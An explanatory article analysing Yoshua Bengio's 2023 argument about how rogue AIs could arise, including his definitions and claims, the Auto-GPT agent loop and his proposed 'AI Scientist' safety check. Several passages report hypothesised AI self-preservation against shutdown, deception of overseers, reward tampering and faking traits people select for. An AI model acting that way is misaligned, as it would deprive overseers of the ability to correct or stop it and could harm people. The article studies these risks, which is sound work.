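# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 account of how rogue AIs may arise

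## Bengio's warnings of 2023 and the terms they use

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data that underlies nearly all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Between May and December 2023 he published a series of essays and official statements in which he argued that AI systems more capable than people could act in ways catastrophic for humanity, and that nobody yet knew how to rule this out. He calls such a system a potentially rogue AI, which *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", and that might endanger societies, the human species or the biosphere. The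 definition covers any system with this potential, whether or not it causes harm.

In 2023 Bengio decided to spend the rest of his career on reducing catastrophic AI risks and developing AI for everyone's benefit, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. This led him to found LawZero, a non-profit organisation for building trustworthy AI, in 2025. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. In his speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio named three global threats that already appear in the 2023 texts: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

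### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio gave his own account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he wrote partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said. He wrote that he had tried to describe a doubt about whether his research, which aimed to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence, still agreed with his values.

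Years earlier, Bengio had read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose objectives do not match human intentions. Bengio understood the argument "intellectually", as he put it, but human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them, and it seemed obvious that society would benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. He also did not see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for human-level AI if it was going to look quite different from current methods. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he kept working on giving neural networks the capacity for deliberate reasoning.

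*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript from 2019, complicates this account a little. It records a public online exchange, moderated by Bengio, over whether a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off. Bengio took a middle position, saying it was not clear that researchers could solve the problem of misaligned values, but it was reasonable to think that they would. He then raised a worry the others had hardly touched, asking how anyone could guarantee "that no single human will act stupidly", or more likely greedily, and unleash dangerous AIs. He added that one did not need superintelligent machines to be concerned about that. Yet in the 2023 essay he writes that it had never crossed his mind to ask whether some code should be kept out of everyone's hands. The two statements are only just compatible, since he could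 have seen the danger of misuse in 2019 without drawing any conclusion from it about his field's habit of publishing everything, and it seems that he did.

Bengio began to change his view after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and showed clear progress in reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. This progress probably came from more computing power and longer training or better data, without any new principle. Bengio had also spent over two years on his own training method, which might close the rest of the gap. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. Over the same months, he noticed how easily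 someone with bad intentions could redirect an innocuous model. He began to read the AI safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's 2023 warnings mostly concern timing. Russell had already argued that a capable machine might work against its makers, and Bengio does not report finding a better argument. He came to believe that such machines were close, so an argument he had thought relevant to a distant future now concerned his grandson, then 20 months old. He acknowledges that feeling plays a part. Much of the essay is about how painful it is for researchers to suspect that their own work does harm, and how that pain might bias them towards comforting arguments. He adds that his own thinking is most likely still biased.

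### The texts in order

Bengio's first public steps were signatures. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that called for a temporary halt to the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May he and Hinton joined the heads of AI companies in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war; LeCun, who worked for Meta, publicly disagreed. On 22 June he and the MIT researcher Max Tegmark defended the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto, and lost to LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute on a swing of three points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). (The audience had started out 67 to 33 in favour of the resolution, as the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark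 lose a debate about AI x-risk* notes, so most of it still agreed with the losing side.)

The written case is spread over seven texts:

- 7 May: in *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* Bengio proposed an AI that would explain the world but have no goals and take no actions, and gave a short account of why goals are dangerous.
- 22 May: *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is his fullest statement of the argument, with formal definitions, two hypotheses, three claims and several routes to disaster.
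- 24 June: in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he answered 22 objections from an imagined sceptic and asked readers to put probabilities on four statements. He wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".
- 25 July: in his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee he described three kinds of harm and four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well aligned it is, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world.
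- 12 August: the essay on psychological dimensions gave the personal history above.
- September: in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build defensive AI against rogue AIs.
- 6 December: in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a Senate forum he gave three reasons why an AI could end up with harmful goals, and asked that developers of potentially catastrophic systems show them to be safe before full training.

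A joint paper with Hinton and others, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), came out in October.

In his blog posts, Bengio argues with other researchers about whether a rogue AI is possible at all. He mostly asks for laws in his official statement to the Senate, where he discusses the extreme cases alongside harms that were already happening, such as loan software biased against people of colour.

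### What the terms mean

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". ChatGPT uses this ability to answer questions. Bengio told the senators that in a few months ChatGPT had absorbed text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. A language model responds only when someone writes to it. In May 2023 Bengio judged that such models had "little or no agency".

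Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A program for the board game Go plays many games and earns a reward for each win, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the moves that led to wins. The reward is a number, and whoever sets up the training decides what earns it. Bengio uses Go in the FAQ to show how completely this method can make a machine pursue a single aim. Developers also apply it to language models by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Bengio points out that this trains a model to please and convince the raters, which can differ from telling the truth.

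An agent is an AI system that plans and acts to reach a goal. Bengio's standard example, used in four of the seven texts, is Auto-GPT, a program from the spring of 2023 that wraps ChatGPT in other software. The wrapper prompts ChatGPT for a way to reach the user's goal, then carries out the answer on the internet without a person approving each step. Bengio calls acting without such approval "autonomy", and he also uses the word for a system that sets its own goals or subgoals. In his view, Auto-GPT was not dangerous, because its model was not clever enough, but it showed how little work it takes to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts.

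A goal is what an agent tries to bring about, and a subgoal is something the agent adopts to help achieve that goal. An agent told to cure cancer might adopt the subgoal of disrupting a molecular pathway that cancer cells use to evade the immune system. Nobody gave it that subgoal, and the person who asked for the cure may not have foreseen it.

Alignment is the match between what people intend and what an AI system pursues. Bengio explains to the senators why it is difficult by comparing writing a goal for an AI to writing a contract. When one company hires another, it cannot list every circumstance that might arise, so the hired company can follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. Small cases of misalignment were already common in 2023, such as chatbots that insulted their users and face-recognition systems that worked worse on Black people.

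In the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio uses this idea to sort harms by who is misaligned with whom. If a criminal runs a fraud with an AI that does as it is told, the criminal is misaligned with society. If a company's software discriminates against women and the company never wanted that, the software is misaligned with the company. Under loss of control, the AI is misaligned with its operator and with everyone else. This sorting also explains why Bengio's article calls any powerful AI "rogue" if it attempts to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended the outcome. The term can mislead because in ordinary English a rogue machine has disobeyed someone, while Bengio's definition also covers an AI that obeys a murderer.

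Bengio's terms for capability also changed during the year. In May he wrote of "superintelligent" AI, smarter than humans across the board. His June FAQ uses "superhuman" for AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" for superhuman AI that would be a significant threat to humanity if it had goals whose execution could be catastrophic. The skills he lists for superdangerous AI include strategic reasoning, persuasion, developing new technology and hacking. This standard is lower than superintelligence, and he lowers it further by adding that an AI need not surpass people at every task to be a potential threat. "Superdangerous", like "potentially rogue", describes what a system could do under certain goals, so an AI with harmless goals can still be superdangerous.

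### Changes made after publication

Bengio has edited both of the May essays, so the text on his site sometimes differs from what people read in 2023. Readers copied both in full when they appeared, so the versions can be compared.

The opening argument of *AI Scientists* has changed most, from a general worry about subgoals to two specific worries, human malice and an AI that protects itself. In the version of 7 May 2023, the danger begins when people give AI systems goals, because the systems may then create subgoals "not well-aligned with what we really want", so even a well-meant goal can lead to harm. In the version on the site today, Bengio starts from AI systems that can plan and act, and whose goals could be "malicious in the wrong hands" or could include or lead to self-preservation. He also adds a scenario in which some people want to turn the AI off, and it tries to prevent this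 by turning them off or finding a way to control them.

The cancer example changed in the same direction. Bengio originally imagined that the cure might also interfere with human reproduction and so endanger the species. He replaced that ending with a statement that we should expect AI systems to form subgoals of avoiding shutdown and to use deception to achieve them. He also added passages on AI systems that tamper with their own reward and on quantitative guarantees of safety. In the proposed design, he moved the task of answering questions from the AI Scientist of the 7 May version to a separate network. He calls this network the "AI Agent" because people could use its answers to act, although it is allowed only to answer.

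Much of the new material resembles what Bengio wrote in the weeks after 7 May. His 22 May essay discusses both people who deliberately build a destructive AI and systems that seize their own reward, and his June FAQ treats self-preservation as a useful subgoal for almost any goal. The edited version therefore makes his first essay look more developed than it was. The original mentioned ill-intentioned people only near the end, as a problem for regulators.

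*How Rogue AIs may Arise* has changed far less. Its definitions, hypotheses and claims are word for word the same. Where Bengio first wrote that rogue AIs are goal-driven, he now writes that "the most likely cases" are, which allows for a dangerous system without goals. He also extended a passage on preventing rogue AIs through a global dictatorship that watches every citizen. He first objected only that this would destroy democracy and human rights. He now adds that it would probably not work, because such a government would care more about keeping its power than about avoiding an AI catastrophe.

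## The argument that a rogue AI could be built

In his essay of 22 May 2023, Bengio sets out his reasoning almost as a proof, with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. In his order they are:

- Definition 1: a potentially rogue AI, as above, is an autonomous AI that could cause a catastrophe.
- Hypothesis 1: "Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines."
- Hypothesis 2: a computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have technological advantages over brains.
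- Definition 2: an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of goals that people gave it, and acts to achieve them.
- Claim 1: if both hypotheses hold, someone could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed.
- Claim 2: such an AI would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
- Claim 3: if both hypotheses hold, someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence.

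Bengio bases Claim 1 on the two hypotheses and on the fact that reinforcement learning already produces systems that pursue goals. He derives Claim 2 from the definitions, without using either hypothesis. Claim 3 combines the first two claims with the premise that alignment can fail. To support that premise, he cites two decades of work in AI safety, which suggests that alignment is hard, "so not obtaining it is clearly possible".

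Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible, but when Bengio introduces Hypothesis 2, he restates the first as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". Knowing that something is possible is different from knowing how to build it. People knew from birds that flight was possible long before they could build an aeroplane. Claim 3 avoids this problem because it applies only once researchers know the principles. The argument therefore doesn't include a date, and Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years comes from his separate judgement of how fast research is moving.

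### Whether a computer can match a brain

Bengio writes that Hypothesis 1 has general scientific consensus because biologists agree that brains are complex machines. He thinks anyone who rejects it would have to believe in a supernatural ingredient or give up computational functionalism. He describes computational functionalism as the hypothesis that intelligence, and even consciousness, can be reduced to causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the hardware.

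Rejecting computational functionalism is less drastic than it may sound. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on whether AI could be conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from plain functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, just as a heart might be defined as anything that pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism adds that what mental states do is process information. Someone could accept the first view and reject the second, for instance because pain affects hormones as well as data.

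The report breaks computational functionalism into three claims that a critic can dispute one by one:

- A computer could in principle calculate what the brain does.
- The simulation would be feasible on hardware that someone could build.
- The simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on.

The Church–Turing thesis does not settle the first of these, though people often suppose it does. It holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that a systematic procedure can compute, but it does not establish that a brain follows such a procedure. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls the inference from the thesis to brains the "Church-Turing fallacy". The argument needs a stronger thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in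 *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, and call it a widely accepted conjecture. That seems a fairer description than "consensus". Biologists do agree that brains are machines, but it doesn't follow that a digital computer can do whatever a machine does.

The best-known dissenter is the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate. Stuart Hameroff has proposed that these happen in microtubules, structures inside neurons. The mainstream reply uses a calculation that Max Tegmark published in 2000. He found that the quantum states such a theory requires would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain. The relevant brain activity takes a thousandth of a second or longer, at least ten billion times as long, so the states would vanish too soon to affect it. If he is right, ordinary numerical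 methods could in principle simulate a brain.

Hypothesis 1, though, requires only that some machine perform as well as a person, by whatever method, so it mostly doesn't depend on whether brains can be simulated. The last of the three claims matters mainly for consciousness. A simulated chess player can win a real game, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Bengio invited the confusion by putting intelligence and consciousness in one sentence, but he later separated them. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, his July 2024 post, answers people who say that AI will never be conscious or truly intelligent. He replies that AGI, or human-level AI, may not need consciousness, and that the danger depends on what a system can do and what it intends. He agrees that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means thinking the way humans do, but he considers the point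 a distraction.

Chandaria and colleagues also treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, so a philosopher can reject computational functionalism about consciousness and still accept everything that Hypothesis 1 requires. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sorts objections to digital consciousness by strength. Some deny that computation is what matters without ruling out a conscious computer, some say that the right structure would be hard to achieve, and some say that a conscious computer is impossible. If the same classification is applied to intelligence, only an argument for impossibility would contradict Hypothesis 1, while an argument from difficulty would imply a later date for human-level AI.

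By late 2026, AI systems had settled part of this dispute. They had done difficult intellectual work, so a theory on which digital computers cannot do such work is no longer tenable. Genewein and colleagues report that AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. It also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them, and it translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Hypothesis 1 covers the whole range of human intelligence, however, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to count as human-level AI.

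### What a digital computer adds

Hypothesis 2 is that a machine able to learn as well as a person would surpass human intelligence. Bengio gives two main reasons. An AI can copy itself to other computers and pool what the copies learn, and it can take in far more information than a person, including most of the text on the internet.

Geoffrey Hinton explained the pooling in a Cambridge lecture three days after Bengio's essay came out. According to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), knowledge that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware is lost when that hardware fails. A learner that depends on its hardware in this way can pass its knowledge on only by teaching, which Hinton calls slow and painful. But digital copies of one model can each train on different data. Each copy calculates how its parameters, the adjustable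 numbers that store what a neural network has learned, should change. The copies then average these changes and all adopt the result, so each one gains from the data the others trained on.

In his August essay Bengio contrasts this with speech, which transmits 39 bits per second. The figure comes from the CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, which compares 17 languages. Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers measured how many syllables the speakers said per second and how hard each syllable was to predict from the one before. Languages with less informative syllables, such as Spanish, were spoken faster, and all 17 languages transmitted roughly 39 bits per second.

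A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second would send them in 160 seconds, about 2.6 billion times faster.

That ratio doesn't measure relative intelligence, because most of those 16 trillion bits are not knowledge in the sense in which a person knows something. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an average adult has learned 12.5 million bits about how English works, most of it the meanings of words. At 39 bits per second, someone could recite that in 89 hours. Children take 18 years to learn it, at nearly 2,000 bits a day, which is about fifty seconds of speech. The rate of speech can hardly be what limits them, since they have to work out what the words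 mean and a faster connection would not do that for them.

Copying a model's parameters also produces a second model exactly as clever as the first, so the advantage lies in combining experience, which has limits too. Genewein and colleagues note that AIs of the same kind can share raw learning signals, but that watching what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. They also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that narrow bandwidth helps people. Because humans can say so little per second, they have to compress the world into concepts, which a machine without that pressure might never develop. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human text do seem to pick up human concepts, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

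The numbers support the conclusion that if a computer could learn as well as a brain, it would accumulate experience much faster. Hypothesis 2 assumes that equal ability. Bengio acknowledges that evolution has given brains inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies that help them learn, which AI systems lacked in 2023. ChatGPT was trained on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text, which suggests that it made up for weaker learning with more text. It also compensated by using more electricity. By Bengio's figures, a brain runs on about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips on about a million, as much as 80,000 brains. He takes this to mean that evolution had to search among low-power designs, while engineers can use designs that need more power. It also means that, in 2023, only organisations able to pay for that much power could bring about what Hypothesis 2 describes.

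In 2024 Bengio responded to people who accept human-level AI but think humans are already near the peak of possible intelligence. He argued that computers already surpass people at many specialised tasks, and that a machine would only have to match the best AI researchers, not every human ability. A company that had trained one such model could run hundreds of thousands of instances without a break, and these could design a better successor, possibly within months. This version of the argument doesn't depend on comparing how fast people and computers communicate, only on a competent model being copied easily. It has gained support from people who build AI systems. Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026) that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

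It is less certain how far such a process would go. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they note that progress in a field can require more and more research effort, and that fast growth in finite systems usually slows down. Nobody knows when AI research would reach that slowdown. Their list of results from 2026 fits a weak form of Hypothesis 2, in which machines overtake people in one field after another, but it does not yet show an AI that is better than people at everything.

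### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The phrase "surpass human intelligence" implies that intelligence comes in degrees. A critic may object that intelligence is a collection of abilities with no common unit. If a system were better than any mathematician at mathematics but worse than a child at tying shoelaces, it would make little sense to ask whether it was above or below the human level. Bengio defines superintelligence as being smarter than humans across the board, which avoids this problem only by requiring a machine to outperform humans at everything.

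One reply is to construct a scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed scoring an agent by its average performance on all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. This yields a continuum, and Genewein and colleagues use it to make sense of "more intelligent". They do not apply the score literally, and they accept that real systems can have jagged profiles. An average also hides which tasks a system is good at, which matters for safety. Two systems could have the same score although one is excellent at hacking and the other at weather forecasting.

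In his FAQ, Bengio drops the requirement instead, because an AI that had mastered language could do great harm without any skill in robotics. It could manipulate people through emotional connection, or pay them to act for it. Organised crime groups would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that the client was an AI. He adds that even a virus, "the least intelligent entity", could destroy humanity.

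The virus example shows that something can be deadly without being intelligent, but that is hardly an argument about superintelligence. The point about language is stronger, and Bengio has since built on it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that there may be no definite "AGI moment". They expect the risk to rise steadily as particular abilities, such as persuasion and hacking, improve.

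This answers the objection about scales, but it changes the argument. An AI that is better than everyone at everything clearly has the means to do catastrophic harm. If it is better only at persuasion and programming, someone has to show that those two abilities are enough and that people could not use their remaining advantages to stop it. The formal argument in the May essay doesn't need this step because it assumes the AI is superior at everything. Once Bengio drops that assumption, the argument depends on the empirical question of which combinations of skills are dangerous.

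### From a superintelligent agent to a potentially rogue one

Bengio supports Claim 1 by combining the two hypotheses with existing training methods. Engineers already use reinforcement learning to train systems to pursue goals with some success, and he sees no reason why a superintelligent system could not be trained the same way. He expects that people will be able to state its goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give it a harmful one, even if the AI understood that goal imperfectly.

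Claim 2 then says that such an AI is potentially rogue if nothing guarantees that it will avoid harm. Bengio calls this "basically a consequence" of his definitions. "Potentially rogue" means that an AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI that is smarter than everyone, which for Bengio includes knowing how to influence people's emotions, would be able to cause one, and it could do so if its goals do not rule out harm. It might do so without hostility. In Bengio's example, an AI is asked to fix the climate and finds that people are an obstacle.

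Claim 2 therefore applies so widely because it demands a guarantee, which is a very high standard. A government with nuclear weapons could kill a large fraction of humanity, and no constitution guarantees that it never will. Companies also fail this standard, since Bengio describes how they follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. By this standard, many existing institutions are potentially rogue. The label also applies equally to an AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe and an AI with an even chance, so people can't use it to judge how worried to be.

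The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the essay for general readers in 2023, gives a different version of this step, that a superintelligent agent with dangerous goals could behave catastrophically if someone built one. This version is easier to accept but narrower than Claim 2, which also covers an AI whose goals seem harmless but do not guarantee that it will avoid harm.

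Bengio anticipates part of the criticism, granting that harm may never follow and that researchers may learn to build well-aligned AI. He replies that they have not yet learned how, and that the difference in power between the AI and humans may amplify a slight misalignment. In the FAQ, he explains that the same flaw does less damage among people because most have comparable intellects and many weaker people can join forces against a stronger one, which is part of what democracy is for. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that bargains tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict.

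This is a good answer to the comparison with governments. If a president wants to start a nuclear war, officers may refuse and enemies will retaliate, so the world can get by without a guarantee of the president's good character. Humanity might have no such check on a superintelligence. But the answer assumes that nothing else, including other AIs, would be strong enough to restrain the system, and this premise appears in neither the definitions nor the hypotheses. Without it, demanding a guarantee only from AI looks arbitrary.

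### From "could" to "will"

According to Claim 3, someone could build an AI that could do catastrophic harm. Bengio raises and accepts the objection that such a rogue AI may never be built, even if it could be. He replies that there are several scenarios in which people would build one, either deliberately or because they did not foresee the consequences.

Bengio is less careful a few lines later, when he introduces the first scenario by writing that knowing the recipe for a rogue AI is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 doesn't support this, because it covers only what someone could do after researchers discover the principles of superintelligence, not whether they ever will. It is reasonable to believe that they will, and more so given the results of 2026, but the evidence for that belief is the progress of the research rather than the proof.

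The possibility becomes a catastrophe only if somebody with enough skill and money builds the system, the system has a harmful goal, and it acts on that goal and succeeds. A person might supply the goal, or the system might arrive at it while pursuing another one. The hypotheses don't establish that any of this will happen, so a reader can accept all three claims and still think the danger is remote.

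Much depends on how many people can try. If a single careful laboratory has the recipe, and the chance that it builds a rogue AI in a given year is one in a thousand, it might not build one for centuries. If a thousand groups have the recipe and each runs the same risk independently, the chance that at least one of them builds a rogue AI within a year is 63 percent. This is why Bengio worries so much about a publicly available recipe, and why he thinks that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence would not be enough, since everyone able to build an unsafe one would also have to refrain.

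## Giving an AI goals and autonomy

Users can turn a model that only answers questions into one that acts, as they did with Auto-GPT. So a model that is harmless when released can later become part of a potentially rogue AI without any change to the model itself.

### How a loop turns answers into actions

Suppose someone wants the cheapest Friday train from Montreal to Toronto. A model that only answers can suggest where to look. Auto-GPT surrounds the same model with an ordinary program that works in a loop:

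1. The user writes down a goal, here "find the cheapest Friday train and save the details in a file".
2. The program sends the model a prompt that contains the goal, a list of possible actions (searching the web, opening a page, writing a file) and a record of what has happened so far. The prompt ends with a request for the next action.
3. The model returns some text, such as an instruction to search for train fares.
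4. The program treats this text as a command and carries it out.
5. The program adds the search results to the record and goes back to step 2, until the model returns a command to stop.

In each round the model continues a text, as it always does. In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that when the input states a goal, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. The model doesn't have to be retrained to pursue the goal, because the goal is in the prompt. The record serves as the system's memory. Along the way the model may propose subgoals that the user never mentioned, such as opening an account with the railway.

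By default, Auto-GPT needed its user's approval for each action, but users could remove this step by turning on "continuous mode". Within weeks of its release, somebody had used the program to run Chaos-GPT, an agent given the goal of destroying humanity.

Auto-GPT worked badly in 2023, largely because errors compound over many steps. If a model chooses a sensible action 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has less than an 8 percent chance of getting through 50 steps. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 95 percent. Putting a better model in the same loop can therefore turn a useless agent into a dependable one, without any new idea about how to build agents. This is why Bengio could consider Auto-GPT harmless and still treat it as a warning.

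AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Bengio explains in *AI Scientists* that even a safe oracle isn't enough to get the benefits of superhuman AI without the danger, because its answers can direct an agent. If a question contains a goal and the latest measurements from the outside world, the answer is the next action to take.

Bengio and colleagues later analysed this in terms of three properties: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are what a system can do in the world; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence includes knowledge and reasoning. They claim that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of control, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most such cases. Auto-GPT's loop adds affordances and a goal to a model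 that is already intelligent. Since intelligence is the most expensive of the three to develop, the developer of an oracle has already done the hard work for anyone who wants to build an agent.

### Why people would build agents

Most people who pay for AI would rather it did the work that an oracle leaves to its user. Bengio expected armies preparing for cyberwar and companies competing for market share to find that AI systems are stronger when given more autonomy. He also thought that many researchers find it exciting to create human-like entities, with emotions or even consciousness, and would therefore give machines as much agency as people have.

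Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a net present value of about 10 quadrillion US dollars, roughly a hundred times the world's annual economic output. They compare the resulting race to build it with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments risked a war that both would have lost. They also suspect motivated reasoning, since developers have financial reasons to believe the risk is small and like to think they are doing good.

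Someone who accepts Bengio's whole argument might still build an agent. A company that expects its rivals to build one anyway would lose customers by holding back, and the world would be in nearly the same danger. Every competitor can reason this way, so Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution.

In December 2023, Bengio raised with the Senate forum a slower version of the problem, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI. A bank, for example, might start by letting an AI recommend which loans to approve. If the officers who overrule it are slower and more often wrong, the bank has little reason to keep paying them to check. Some years later, nobody at the bank can judge a loan without the system. Each step was sensible and reversible when the bank took it, but reversing all of them together would be very hard. The joint paper of October 2023 attributes this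 to competition, since organisations that keep paying for human checks may lose to those that stop.

### Selection among AI systems

The last route in the May essay requires neither a malicious builder nor a badly chosen goal. Bengio argues that competition between AI systems resembles biological evolution, and he cites *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks starts from a well-known point in evolutionary theory, that natural selection doesn't require genes. It needs only three conditions, and Bengio's account of AI development meets each of them:

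- Variation: thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers change the code of AI systems or the instructions in their prompts.
- Selection: people keep the versions that are most useful to them.
- Copying: people share the recipes that worked, so later systems resemble successful earlier ones.

Bengio writes that such a process pushes "exponentially hard" towards whatever it rewards. Suppose a more autonomous version of an assistant starts with 1 percent of the market, and in every round of copying its numbers grow by a factor 10 percent larger than its rival's. It overtakes the rival after 49 rounds, even if nobody decided to favor autonomous assistants.

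Bengio expects autonomy to be one of the winning traits for two reasons. An AI that can act is able to seek out the information it needs, so it learns faster. It can also deceive people more effectively, at first for the benefit of whoever set its goals.

This argument explains growing autonomy better than it explains a drive to survive. Wheat has no goals, yet it covers more land than almost any other crop because people find it useful. Similarly, an AI could exist in millions of copies without any tendency to protect itself. Selection would favour such a tendency only if it helped a system get copied, for instance if an agent hid its faults from the people deciding whether to replace it. Bengio explains the drive to survive with a further assumption, that some AI discovers how to seize its own reward and then has to survive to keep it.

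A critic can also object that people control this selection. They bred dogs from wolves, and most dogs are gentle, so perhaps customers will breed gentle AI. The objection has some merit, because an assistant that deletes its owner's files will lose customers. But breeders select for what they notice and want. They bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe, and some people breed dogs to fight. A capable AI might also work out what people are selecting for and fake it, which a dog can't do. And people might not get another chance after a mistake with a superhuman AI, as a breeder does after one bad dog.

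The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that in April 2026 Bengio compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger, which may be fun while the tiger is small, but its owner cannot know what it will be like as an adult.

### The AI Scientist

Bengio modelled his alternative, the AI Scientist, on an ideal theoretical physicist who reads everything, including reports of other people's experiments, but runs no experiments. The AI Scientist generates theories that could explain the data, and a separate network learns from these theories to answer questions.

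The method is Bayesian inference, a way of dividing belief among competing theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories. In the version Bengio and colleagues describe, the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory, so with a binary code each extra bit halves it. The system multiplies this prior by the likelihood, the probability the theory assigns to the observed data. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives each theory's posterior, its probability given the data. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers, weighted by their posteriors.

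In a passage he added to the essay after May 2023, Bengio uses this average as a safety check. Before an AI acts, the system estimates the probability that the action will cause major harm, and it rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold people chose.

For example, a city might want to kill the algae in its reservoir with a new chemical. Under the breakdown theory, the chemical decays within days, while under the build-up theory it accumulates in fish and poisons the people who eat them. The build-up theory takes two more bits to state. Some fish in a trial pond have fallen ill, which was twice as likely under the build-up theory as under the breakdown theory.

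| | Breakdown theory | Build-up theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood of the sick fish | 30% | 60% |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Posterior | 67% | 33% |
| Chance of major harm if the theory is true | 0.1% | 30% |

The average chance of harm is 0.67 × 0.1% + 0.33 × 30%, or about 10 percent. If the city has set its threshold at 1 percent, the system rejects the plan. An AI that relied only on the more probable theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent and approve the plan. Bengio thinks ordinary training can produce this mistake, because a network that settles on one theory fits the data as well as a network that keeps both.

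More evidence can change the decision. Suppose the city tests the fish and finds no trace of the chemical, a result 20 times as likely if the breakdown theory is true as if it is false. The odds in favour of that theory rise from 2:1 to 40:1, the average risk falls to 0.8 percent, and the plan passes.

The check can miss a danger that none of the listed theories includes. If the real danger is that the chemical reacts with chlorine at the waterworks, and neither theory includes this, the 0.8 percent is meaningless. Bengio proposes letting a large neural network generate theories of any length, one at a time, so that nobody has to list them in advance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

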